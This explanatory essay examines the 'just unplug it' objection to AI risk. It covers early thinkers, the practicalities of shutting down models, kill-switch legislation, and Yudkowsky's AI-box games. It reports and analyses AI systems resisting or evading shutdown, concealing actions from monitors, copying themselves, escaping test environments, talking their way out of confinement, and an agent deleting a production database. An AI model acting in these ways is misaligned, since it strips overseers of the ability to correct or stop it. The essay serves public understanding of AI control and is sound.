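# "Just unplug it": the off-switch objection to AI risk and the replies to it

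## The objection and the people who make it

The unplug objection is the claim that a dangerous artificial intelligence would not be a grave threat, because people could switch it off. Since the 2010s, researchers and public figures have increasingly voiced the worry that developers will build AI systems more capable than people and then lose control of them, meaning that those responsible for a system can no longer correct or stop it. To many who hear this, the natural response is that someone could unplug the computer. The blogger behind Conscious Entities recalled in 2016 a colleague who held that computers would never be dangerous, because if they "got cheeky, you could just pull the plug out".

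Written out as an argument, the objection goes like this:

1. AI systems run on computers.
2. Computers need electrical power.
3. People control the power.
4. So people can stop any AI system that turns dangerous.
5. People would in fact stop it before it did grave harm.
6. So a dangerous AI system is no grave threat.

Most speakers stop at line 4 and leave the listener to infer the rest. Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems run on computers or that computers need power. Line 3, the claim that people control the power, is more contentious. It is plainly true if the machine does nothing while someone reaches for the switch, but much less clear if the machine works to keep itself running. Disputes over whether an AI would resist shutdown, and whether it would be clever enough to succeed, are therefore disputes about line 3.

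The step from there to line 4 is logically weak. Every computer in the world may have somebody who can cut its power, but that doesn't mean any one person, or any group able to act together, can cut the power to all the computers a given system runs on. Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at the French research centre CNRS, told the news agency AFP that no single person controls AI as a whole, though whoever controls the machines and services that a particular system depends on can shut that system down (RTL Today, *Debate over potential dangers*, 2026). Line 5 holds only if people notice the danger in time, agree that it is a danger, and accept what they will lose by stopping.

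### What there is to unplug

The size of the gap before line 4 depends on what "an AI system" refers to. A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by adjusting these numbers repeatedly until a computer that calculates with them gives useful output. Anyone with access to the file can copy it. To use the model, a computer loads the weights and calculates with them, and each such process is a running copy. Cutting the power to a computer stops the copy running on it, but doesn't erase the stored weights or stop copies running on other computers.

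Companies run their large models in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised computers with heavy-duty power and cooling. A popular service runs many copies of a model at once, often across several sites, which is known as distributed deployment. Some developers keep their models' weights private, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it has been published.

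An AI agent is a model set up to take actions over many steps, such as running programs or using websites, whereas a plain chatbot returns one answer and waits. An agent can therefore change things on machines other than the one it runs on. "Unplugging it" may mean anything from ending a single process to finding every copy of a file.

### Turing and Wiener

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that BBC radio broadcast on 15 May and again on 3 July, Alan Turing (1951) argued that a suitably programmed computer could fairly be called a brain. Towards the end, he considered why people dislike this idea. A thinking machine might think better than its makers, which would leave their own position uncertain. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel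 greatly humbled as a species.

So the off switch entered the subject as a concession that Turing made for argument's sake. It did not reassure him. He thought the danger was remote, but near enough to cause anxiety. His phrase about strategic moments also implies that the people at the switch can tell when such a moment has come.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, urged readers to reject entirely the popular assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they made. Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He observed that machines already worked much faster than people, and that people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished. Their criticism would then come too late to matter, as when a driver sees a wall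 but hits it before he can brake.

Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles but be unable to stand because no signals reach him about the position of his limbs. The operator may have a working switch but lack the information he needs to decide when to use it, so, in Wiener's words, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He had modest evidence from draughts programs of the time, which could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of learning, with tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

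The machine need not be cunning, or even very fast, for this to happen. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory set to maximise its output of bottles bankrupts an owner who learns six months late that he should have stopped it. The factory does not resist him and he controls the power throughout, so line 3 of the argument holds, but line 5, the assumption that people will act in time, fails. An automatic cut-out can work at machine speed, as a fuse does, but somebody still has to specify beforehand what should trip it, and Wiener expected people not to know that. He advised being quite sure, before starting a machine one cannot efficiently interrupt, that its purpose is the one people really want.

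### Who has made the objection, and in what words

The best-known modern version comes from Bill Nye, the American science educator, in a 2016 video for Big Think. If people can build a computer smart enough to work out that it needs to kill them, Nye said, "we can unplug it". His reason, given a little later, was that "We still control electricity". He also said that about two billion people had no electricity and had more pressing concerns than rogue computers. Raw Story reported that he added on the programme *StarTalk* that someone has to shovel the coal that keeps the robots going, and that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson replied that the machines would control the grid. Fore and Suarez (2024), in *Bill Nye the Science Guy says AI is causing more anxiety*, revived the 2016 remark and applied it to the fears that followed ChatGPT.

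Nye's examples do not support his conclusion well. To show how ordinary AI already was, he cited airport trains, sewer valves and the autopilots he had once worked on, and said that the trains and valves stop if people unplug them. But that would leave the airport without trains and the city without a working sewer, and unplugging an autopilot in the middle of a landing would be worse. The Conscious Entities blogger saw this difficulty in his colleague's version of the objection and asked what would happen if the computer were running air traffic control. He suggested back-up systems and manual substitutes, which is sensible, but somebody has to build them before the emergency.

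Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, collected two more versions of the objection in his March 2017 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. One came from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who asked whether humans wouldn't notice a takeover happening and "then go about turning these computers off". Schmidt made explicit the part of line 5 that Nye left unspoken, that people will notice and then act.

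The other came from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, and it is the most careful form of the objection from those years. Winfield wrote in 2014 that there would be a problem if people built human-equivalent AI, if that AI came to understand its own workings fully, if it then improved itself into a superintelligence, if this began to consume resources, and "if we fail to pull the plug". He called the risk improbable, though not impossible. Failing to pull the plug is one of five conditions that must all hold before disaster, and each condition lowers the odds, so his argument doesn't require the plug to work every time. For illustration, with even odds at each step, the probability of all five is one half to the fifth power, or about 3 percent.

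However, the calculation is sound only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The last probability should be the chance that people fail to unplug a system that has already made itself superintelligent, which could be far higher than the chance that they fail to unplug a present-day computer. If that failure were certain, the 3 percent would become about 6. On these made-up figures, the plug halves the risk, and the other four conditions together reduce it much more.

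Shermer himself argued that AI had developed more slowly than people predicted, so engineers could build in checks at each stage. That was a fair reading in 2017, but it does not describe the years since. An essay in Skeptic magazine made the same appeal to the switch as a joke, describing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer" as "apparently without an off switch". Bostrom's imagined machine turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

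The argument resumed in spring 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the training of larger models. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a forum post that describes how AI might defeat humanity by mundane means, names Shermer, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the economics writer Noah Smith as critics, and responds to them under the heading "Just turn the computer off, bro". The heading is the poster's paraphrase, and it fits two of the three badly. Aaronson, in a blog post on the open letter, wrote that the story leading from a GPT-5 training run to the death of everyone had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill. He was asking for a mechanism, and he does not seem to have been relying on an off switch, since he also allowed that advanced AI might one day need safeguards like those around nuclear weapons.

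Smith, in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), argued that chatbots had no plausible way of ending humanity, partly because they computed only when a person told them to. He conceded that a more general kind of AI "might indeed kill us all". His premise about autonomy no longer holds for AI agents, which carry on through many steps after a single instruction. But even in 2023 he was arguing that there was nothing to fear from chatbots, so the question of stopping them hardly came up.

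The off-switch objection was back in the news in September 2026. *"We'll just unplug it" isn't a plan* (Komando, 2026), a column for a popular American audience, reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September, accusing the leading firms of "gambling with our lives". His farewell post drew more than 90 million views in a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. A day after Komando's column, Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* discussed what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it. In this debate, a kill switch is any prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, whether physical, technical or legal. That same week, one senator's objection blocked the fast-tracking of the AI Kill Switch Act, and Geoffrey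 Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, said that such a switch would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

Nye and Schmidt offered the objection as a reassurance, but in the autumn of 2026 it mostly appeared as a question for experts or a misunderstanding for a columnist to correct. Reynolds (2026), in *If A.I. starts to go off the rails*, took it from a *New Yorker* cover on which a man in a lab coat strains at a plug that will not come out. An Anthropic co-founder told the BBC that kill switches might have to become mandatory, a proposal that makes sense only if AI systems do not already come with them.

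### Three things a speaker may mean

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys the kinds of doubt about AI risk and proposes ways to reduce that doubt. People who make the unplug objection hold three different positions.

Some people who say "just unplug it" mean that AI is harmless. Smith said this about the chatbots of 2023, and President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction as a hoax. If they are right, there is no danger that would require switching AI off. Evidence about what AI systems can do is relevant to this view, unlike evidence about data centres and power supplies.

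Others mean that AI could be dangerous but people could stop it. Schmidt and Winfield argued this way. Strictly speaking, only this position is the unplug objection. Nye moves between the two positions, presenting AI as trains and valves, then as a would-be killer that can be unplugged.

Another group thinks it is confused to talk of machines having aims. Shermer argued that a computer would need emotions to "want" something. A reader of Conscious Entities wrote that a program nobody can turn off is bad programming, and that no "desire driven beings" will spring from it. If this is right, it supports the objection, because a machine with no aims has no motive to interfere with its switch. A reply to Shermer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objected that writers on AI safety constantly warn against treating machines as human. Komando makes the same case in plainer language, saying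 that an AI needs only a goal, not hatred or other feelings. She illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener did in 1960, but unlike Wiener she mentions that the apprentice gets two brooms when he chops the first in half to stop it.

Doubting that machines have aims of their own can also weaken the objection. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, told AFP that debate about kill switches feeds the misleading idea of an AI with a will of its own, and that the more concrete risk is people's growing dependence on these systems. But people who depend on a system have a reason not to switch it off, so Ganascia's view supports line 3 of the argument but weakens line 5.

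Those who take the danger seriously usually give the outwitting reply, that a superhuman AI would foresee the attempt to switch it off and would prevent it or talk people out of it. The Spectator presented both the objection and a reply when it discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that such an AI would destroy humanity. The objection is that a machine that had to trick or bribe people would be showing its weakness, since "we could still pull the plug". Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it might copy itself everywhere first. When people frame the dispute as a contest between humans and a superhuman mind, they tend to overlook three claims that decide it: that an AI system would have reason to avoid shutdown at all, that nobody could reliably stop a system running in many places, and that the people able to stop it might choose not to, because they profit from it or depend on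 it.

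## What switching off an AI system involves

People use "switching it off" to mean at least five different acts, which differ in who can carry them out, how long they take and what they leave behind. The times below are rough estimates for a system that does nothing to hinder the shutdown.

| Act | Who can do it | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one running copy | Whoever administers the computer, or the user who started the task | Seconds | The weights, every other copy, and anything the copy has already set going elsewhere |
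| Cut off a user or an AI agent | The company hosting the model, or the owner of an account or website that the agent uses | Seconds to minutes, once someone has identified the account | The model, which goes on serving everyone else |
| Stop all use of a model | The company hosting it, with any cloud firms that also offer it | Minutes to hours | The weights, and any copies that outsiders run |
| Cut a site's power or network | The site's owner or its staff | Minutes, if staff can also disconnect the backup supply | Weights on disk, and copies at other sites |
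| Delete the weights | Everyone who holds the file | Minutes for each known file, but perhaps never for all of them | Any file that nobody found |

Ending a running copy achieves the least. The software that manages a large service usually restarts any process that stops, so that a crash doesn't interrupt customers, and an operator has to disable these restarts too. Ending the process also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026) recounts how an agent deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026.

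Data centres have batteries and generators that keep them running when the grid fails, so anyone cutting the power has to disconnect those as well. Cutting the network instead leaves the AI system's copies running but unable to affect anything outside the building, which may be preferable if engineers want to study what went wrong.

Deleting the weights comes closest to a permanent stop, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Deletion also destroys evidence and a file that may have cost more than $100 million to produce.

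### Where one operator controls the machines

The unplug objection is strongest when a single company runs a model only on computers it controls. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Hall for the September 2026 Scientific American article that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because someone can literally unplug a cable. Cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough. Defenders can also isolate a system with existing cybersecurity tools if they know where it is running. Vermeer thought that local measures could handle the kinds of incidents seen so far, but that a worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible.

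Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, takes a similar view of present systems. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that he told NBC News that AI systems have "not yet" reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers" and nobody can shut them down. He thought the debate showed how nontechnical some of its participants were, and he wanted policymakers to require monitoring instead.

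One large-scale suspension of AI models has already happened. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it find and exploit security flaws. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Later that month, the department lifted the controls and Anthropic restored access.

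The episode supports the objection, because Anthropic stopped all use of two of its most powerful models after a government order. But it was an easy case, since Anthropic cooperated and ran the service itself, and the concern was what users might do with the models, not that the models would resist. Even so, the control was crude, because Anthropic could not shut out the people the order named without shutting out everyone else.

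Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a shutdown mechanism that would work without anyone reaching a switch. Manufacturers would build each data-centre chip to run only while it keeps receiving a permission signal. "Every minute, some message must come in," he said, and if the authorities send none, the chip stops working. Trains have long had a similar device, the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

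Anyone who blocks the line, whether a saboteur or an AI system, can stop an ordinary stop command from reaching the chip and so prevent the shutdown. If the chip instead needs a permission signal to keep running, blocking the line shuts it down. To keep the chip running without permission, an attacker would have to forge the signal, steal the means of producing it or tamper with the chip. The signal would therefore need something like a digital signature, a code that the chip can check but that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

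Nitzberg's short description of the design leaves several problems unresolved. Chips already in use would lack the feature, and replacing them would take years. A fault at the sender could stop every chip that depends on it, including those running hospital software. The chips also couldn't identify which model they were running, so the authorities would need a record of where the dangerous model was, or would have to stop every chip. Computers would presumably send the message automatically each minute, so somebody would still have to decide to withhold it. Nitzberg called the AI kill switch "more of an aspiration than a reality".

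### Five conditions for a successful stop

A cut-off does nothing until somebody uses it. For a stop to prevent grave harm, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices that the system is doing something dangerous.
2. Someone with the power to stop it decides to do so.
3. The stop reaches every running copy.
4. It does so before the harm.
5. The system stays off.

People who say "just unplug it" are claiming that every copy of the system can be reached. They assume that someone will notice the problem and decide to shut the system down in time, and that nobody will restart it.

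Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions has a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so a procedure that looks reliable at every step would fail about four times in ten. Winfield's argument relied on the same arithmetic, since it listed conditions that must all hold before a disaster, but here the arithmetic counts against the off switch. Even if the plug were certain to reach every copy, the chance of success would rise only to 66 percent.

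Without the assumption of independence, the chance that all five conditions hold could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent, even if each still holds 90 percent of the time. It is 90 percent if the conditions always fail together, and 50 percent if no two ever fail in the same emergency, because the separate failures then add up to half of all cases.

In a real emergency, some steps would probably come at the expense of others, while some would tend to succeed or fail together. An official who waits for better evidence is more likely to make the right decision but less likely to make it in time. A company that monitors its systems carefully has probably also rehearsed a shutdown, and a careless company may well have done neither.

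The most worrying possibility is that some property of the system itself makes every condition less likely to hold. Suppose nine emergencies in ten are ordinary malfunctions, in which each condition holds 98 percent of the time. In the tenth, the system hides what it is doing and copies itself elsewhere, and each condition holds only 18 percent of the time. Each condition still holds in 90 percent of emergencies overall. If the conditions are independent within each kind of emergency, the stop works about 81 percent of the time overall, compared with 59 percent if they were independent across all emergencies. But against the system that hides and copies itself, it works about once in 5,000 attempts. These numbers are invented, but for the same reason, a good record of stopping ordinary malfunctions would be weak evidence that the stop would work against such a system.

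Several of the people Hall interviewed saw difficulties beyond cutting the power. Nitzberg pointed out that people have to judge when a shutdown is warranted, possibly before they have all the information. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, described a kill switch as a set of measures for stopping, isolating or safely degrading a system, and thought it hopeless for a company that had not settled its policies beforehand. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thought the idea of a single switch was too simple for such an interconnected set of technologies. Kahana and Baker both named better monitoring as the key to catching incidents early, which is also what Gates asked for.

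### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lawmakers cannot leave "switch it off" as vague as speakers can, because a company has to know what would count as compliance. The most detailed American attempt is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to write rules requiring the largest AI companies to maintain the technical ability to:

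- stop inference, which is the calculation by which a trained model produces its output;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department has identified as a risk;
- shut the technology down.

The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference, so the department's rules would presumably have to do so. The bill does not mention cutting power to a site.

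The bill covers only the biggest developers. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for instance as a hosted service, and it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Anyone who operates or shares such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The department would revise the definitions every year.

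The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which has to take place outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave under controlled conditions) and other structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
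- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires that someone has been harmed. The last kind is very broad. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but an agent that deletes a customer's database while trying to fix something else might also qualify. The department would have wide discretion over what to treat as an emergency.

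The Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to take proportionate action after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred. A risk alone would not be enough under the bill's wording, although Lieu describes this as a power over models that pose a catastrophic risk. Concealment and resistance to shutdown count as incidents even when they injure nobody, which narrows the difference between the bill and his description. A bigger problem is that companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and an agent can do a great deal of damage in that time.

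The bill also requires the department to consider a graduated scheme that would apply as soon as there is evidence of a credible risk. The measures range from slowing the system down, limiting its computing power or access, and disabling particular capabilities to suspending it or shutting it down. Work that depends on the system could also be moved to a backup or an earlier version. The department must consider whether any measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Lieu presents these steps as the remedy for what happened in June, when, in his view, the government had to improvise with a trade rule that allowed nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

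A company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), tell users how the order affects them, and confirm to the department that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. Fines run to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, far less than the higher fine. A system that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year would bring in more each day than that fine.

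A shutdown under the bill is a suspension, because the weights must be preserved. There are good reasons to keep them, since investigators need the evidence and the government may turn out to have been wrong. But anyone with the weights file could run the system again, so whether it stayed off would depend on the company's security and the resolve of later officials.

Requiring a kill switch appears to be popular. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The release doesn't give the question's wording or the sample size. Someone who favours having a kill switch may still be unwilling to lose a service they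 rely on when an official uses it.

In late November 2026 the bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats had elected him caucus chair on 18 November, which gives him a say in the new Democratic House's agenda in January. In September the Senate blocked a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Its sponsor, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, had sought unanimous consent for it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

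Even if Congress passed Lieu's bill unchanged, it would leave much uncovered. Broadband Breakfast points out that OpenAI's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The bill excludes incidents in testing, and its definitions apply to systems that companies offer to others. A government lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test once they broke into another company's computers, but OpenAI's lawyers could cite the bill's exclusion of "other structured testing" in reply.

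Open-weight models are a clearer gap in the bill, because their developers cannot recall them. Lieu compares the bill to recalls of contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars, but those recalls deal with products that have already left the maker's hands, and the bill has no equivalent for released weights. It does direct the department to consider how companies release their weights when it revises the definitions. In an interview reported in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said his concern was with "advanced closed-weight models". American fines would also mean little to a thief running stolen weights, or to a foreign company with no business in the United States.

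Another House bill would address the problem of finding agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have the government's standards institute develop ways to track AI agents, verify who built and operates them, and revoke their access. Giella quotes Gottheimer as saying that agents are loose in computer networks and "nobody can see them". If so, a company with an effective kill switch might still not know when to use it or which agents to use it on.

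### Other legal versions of the off switch

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability two years earlier. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defined a "full shutdown" as ending the training of a covered model, the operation of any covered model "controlled by a developer", and the operation of all derivatives under the developer's control. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies with certain modifications. Among original models, the bill initially covered those whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly before they started training such a model, and to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when carrying out a shutdown.

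This clause applied earlier than Lieu's bill would, since it covered training and did not depend on a sale. It would have covered an unreleased model of the kind involved in the Hugging Face breach if the model was large enough. SB 1047 also required each developer to describe in detail, in a written safety protocol, the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown. A company that has written down its conditions in advance has less to argue about in an emergency, although it could choose conditions that would hardly ever arise.

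However, the words "controlled by a developer" set the same limit as in Lieu's bill. A company that had published its model's weights could meet the legal definition of a "full shutdown" while thousands of copies kept running elsewhere. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The following year its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, introduced a bill that would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025).

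*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk systems include many used in hiring, policing and border control. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state", which addresses the worry about unplugging an autopilot during a landing. For some systems, halting safely may mean handing over to a person or finishing a manoeuvre first.

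Article 14 covers noticing a problem and deciding whether to act more fully than either American bill. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and override its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which can keep someone from pressing a working off switch. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much oversight a given system needs.

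The European stop button is meant to stop one organisation's use of one system. If a bank halts a faulty program for judging loan applications, the model behind it may keep serving a thousand other customers, and that still counts as a successful stop under Article 14. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has delayed the main deadline for applying these duties to stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The AI Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

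In an interview on 14 September 2026, the BBC asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, whether the company could pull the plug on its systems. Clark answered that most AI companies have ways to do so and that Anthropic has systems in place (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). He then asked whether the law should require a kill switch and whether it should be "verifiable by a third party", and thought that society might eventually want rules on this. He also said that behaviour Anthropic's researchers had seen only in simulations the year before, such as agents trying to escape their test environments, had now appeared in real systems.

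Clark did not commit himself to a particular law, and an executive's word that the switches exist is weak evidence of how well they work. His question about outside checks is still useful for assessing Lieu's bill. The department could investigate a company at any time, but the bill requires a check only after an emergency order, once the company has reported that it has complied. An outside inspector who watched a company stop a model on an ordinary working day could find out how long it took and whether any copies were still running.

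## The reply that a superhuman AI would outwit its operators

According to the outwitting reply, a superhuman AI would obstruct an attempt to shut it down, unlike the models that companies routinely halt. Neil deGrasse Tyson once made the unplug objection and has publicly described how this reply changed his mind. A transcript of the conversation that persuaded him also exists, so readers can compare his account with what he heard.

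### Tyson changes his mind

On 13 February 2018, Tyson chaired a debate on AI at the American Museum of Natural History in New York, where he directs the planetarium. After the audience questions, he described what he called an epiphany from two days before, according to the museum's transcript of the *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*. He had said publicly that he was not afraid of AI because he would unplug it or shoot it if it became unruly. He then heard a podcast in which the writer Sam Harris put this remark to a guest, whose name Tyson had forgotten. As Tyson remembered it, the usual proposal is to keep a powerful AI in a "box", cut off from the internet and the economy, and the guest answered, "It gets out of the box every time."

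Tyson reasoned that because the AI is smarter than he is and understands what he feels and needs, it could make an argument that convinced him to let it out. He thought nobody had to work out what that argument would be. He compared the situation to chimpanzees, who might agree among themselves to stay out of a room that worries them. People can still toss in a banana and catch the chimp that goes after it, because the chimp never imagined that someone would do that. "Yes, we're all going to die," Tyson concluded, then added "No", which got a laugh. He then thanked the panel, and none of the five experts commented on his argument.

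The forgotten guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The episode had come out a week earlier, on 6 February, and MIRI later published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018).

Yudkowsky complained that Tyson had not asked what he himself would do if he were in the box and someone less intelligent stood outside with a gun. Tyson would hardly demand money and an internet connection, since that would get him shot. Human beings, Yudkowsky said, "are not secure software". The brain is complicated and nobody understands it well, so a much smarter mind might influence it by methods that people would not recognise even if they saw them in advance. He compared this to showing someone in the Middle Ages the design of an air conditioner. They would not realise that it cools a room,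 because it relies on physical laws they have never heard of.

| What Yudkowsky told Harris | What Tyson told the museum audience |
|---|---|
| The weak point is the human mind, which a smarter system could influence | The same |
| People cannot foresee everything a smarter opponent might try | The same, with a banana in place of the air conditioner |
| He had played the AI in two role-playing games and talked his way out both times | "Every time", with no mention of games |
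| Some things can be ruled out, as in noughts and crosses or where well-established physics forbids them | Nothing |
| An AI would deceive people because deception helps with a great many goals | Nothing |

Yudkowsky did not say "every time" in his answer about the box. Tyson may have got the phrase from the two games. If so, he based a general claim about superhuman machines on a report about two people.

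The most serious omission in Tyson's version is the AI's motive. Harris had raised this issue, remarking that a machine that sets out to manipulate people sounds like pure anthropomorphism to anyone new to the subject. Yudkowsky answered "Instrumental convergence!", his term for the idea that very different goals call for similar strategies, much as a conman who only wants money will still tell lies. Tyson's AI gets out because it can, and then it "controls the world". His chimpanzee comparison makes the missing motive hard to notice, because the listener already knows that the people want to catch the chimp.

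Before Tyson heard the episode, Harris had also moved from Tyson's subject, shutting a machine down, to the different problem of keeping one locked in. An off switch works best on a single system at a known site, such as an AI in a sealed room. Talking a guard into opening the door defeats the switch only if the AI can then copy itself elsewhere, or do its damage, before someone reconsiders and switches it off.

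Tyson chaired another debate on AI on 17 March 2026, with a panel that included Eric Schmidt and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Schmidt, who had once asked whether people wouldn't simply turn the computers off, now said that superintelligence could be contained and that AI would control AI. Tyson sided with Soares. In his closing remarks, published in the museum's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), he called that branch of AI lethal, said "No one should build it", and asked for a treaty. He did not mention keeping an AI in a box this time, but argued from the Cold War, when the prospect of mutual destruction led governments to negotiate.

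The idea of confining an AI to a box had become rather dated by then. One speaker, evidently Soares, recalled having to answer people who insisted that nobody would be dumb enough to put such an AI on the internet. The transcript attributes the remark to Schmidt, but it fits only Soares. Companies now routinely connect AI agents to the internet.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky's games began with Nathan Russell, a mailing list member who was sure that he could always refuse to let an AI out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private text chat and pay Russell $10 if he kept refusing. They played in March 2002, and Russell let him out. David McFadzean had seen this happen but still could not imagine anything that would persuade him to do the same. In July, he let Yudkowsky out in a game with $20 at stake. Yudkowsky told the list in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that this second game took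 about four hours.

The only fixed rules in these two games were a minimum of two hours and secrecy. Yudkowsky afterwards published a fuller set, and said that he had kept to the restrictions on the AI player both times:

- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may resist in any way, including by being illogical or just refusing.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let the AI out. Tricking someone into typing the words does not count.
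- The AI player can promise anything inside the story but cannot offer or threaten anything in real life.
- The AI player decides how any test turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can hand one over and it works.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without a committee or advice from friends.
- Neither player ever reveals what they said, unless both agree.

The gatekeeper also may not arrange for the AI's hardware to be destroyed as soon as it argues for its freedom, at least until the minimum time has passed, so Tyson's gun would have been against the rules. The games tested whether a person would release the AI but excluded the response that people who say "just unplug it" have in mind.

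Yudkowsky told Harris about the two wins, but he had already given the rest of his record in a 2008 blog post, *Shut up and do the impossible!* After strangers began offering stakes of thousands of dollars, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He had won three of the five games. Even if those games were a fair sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent. They weren't a fair sample, because the later opponents stood to lose far more money and, Yudkowsky thought, were curious rather than truly convinced that no AI could persuade them. Nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

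The secrecy makes the results even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky justified it by saying that anyone who read a winning argument would say it would never have worked on them, which is probably true. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the argument would work on a real guard, who would be risking a job and perhaps many lives instead of $10. Michael Wiik, another member of the list, objected in 2002 that the games would prove nothing, since the person playing the AI could lie, even when promising to obey the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper is the one who has to announce the release. This addresses the suspicion that he made up his wins but leaves their significance unclear.

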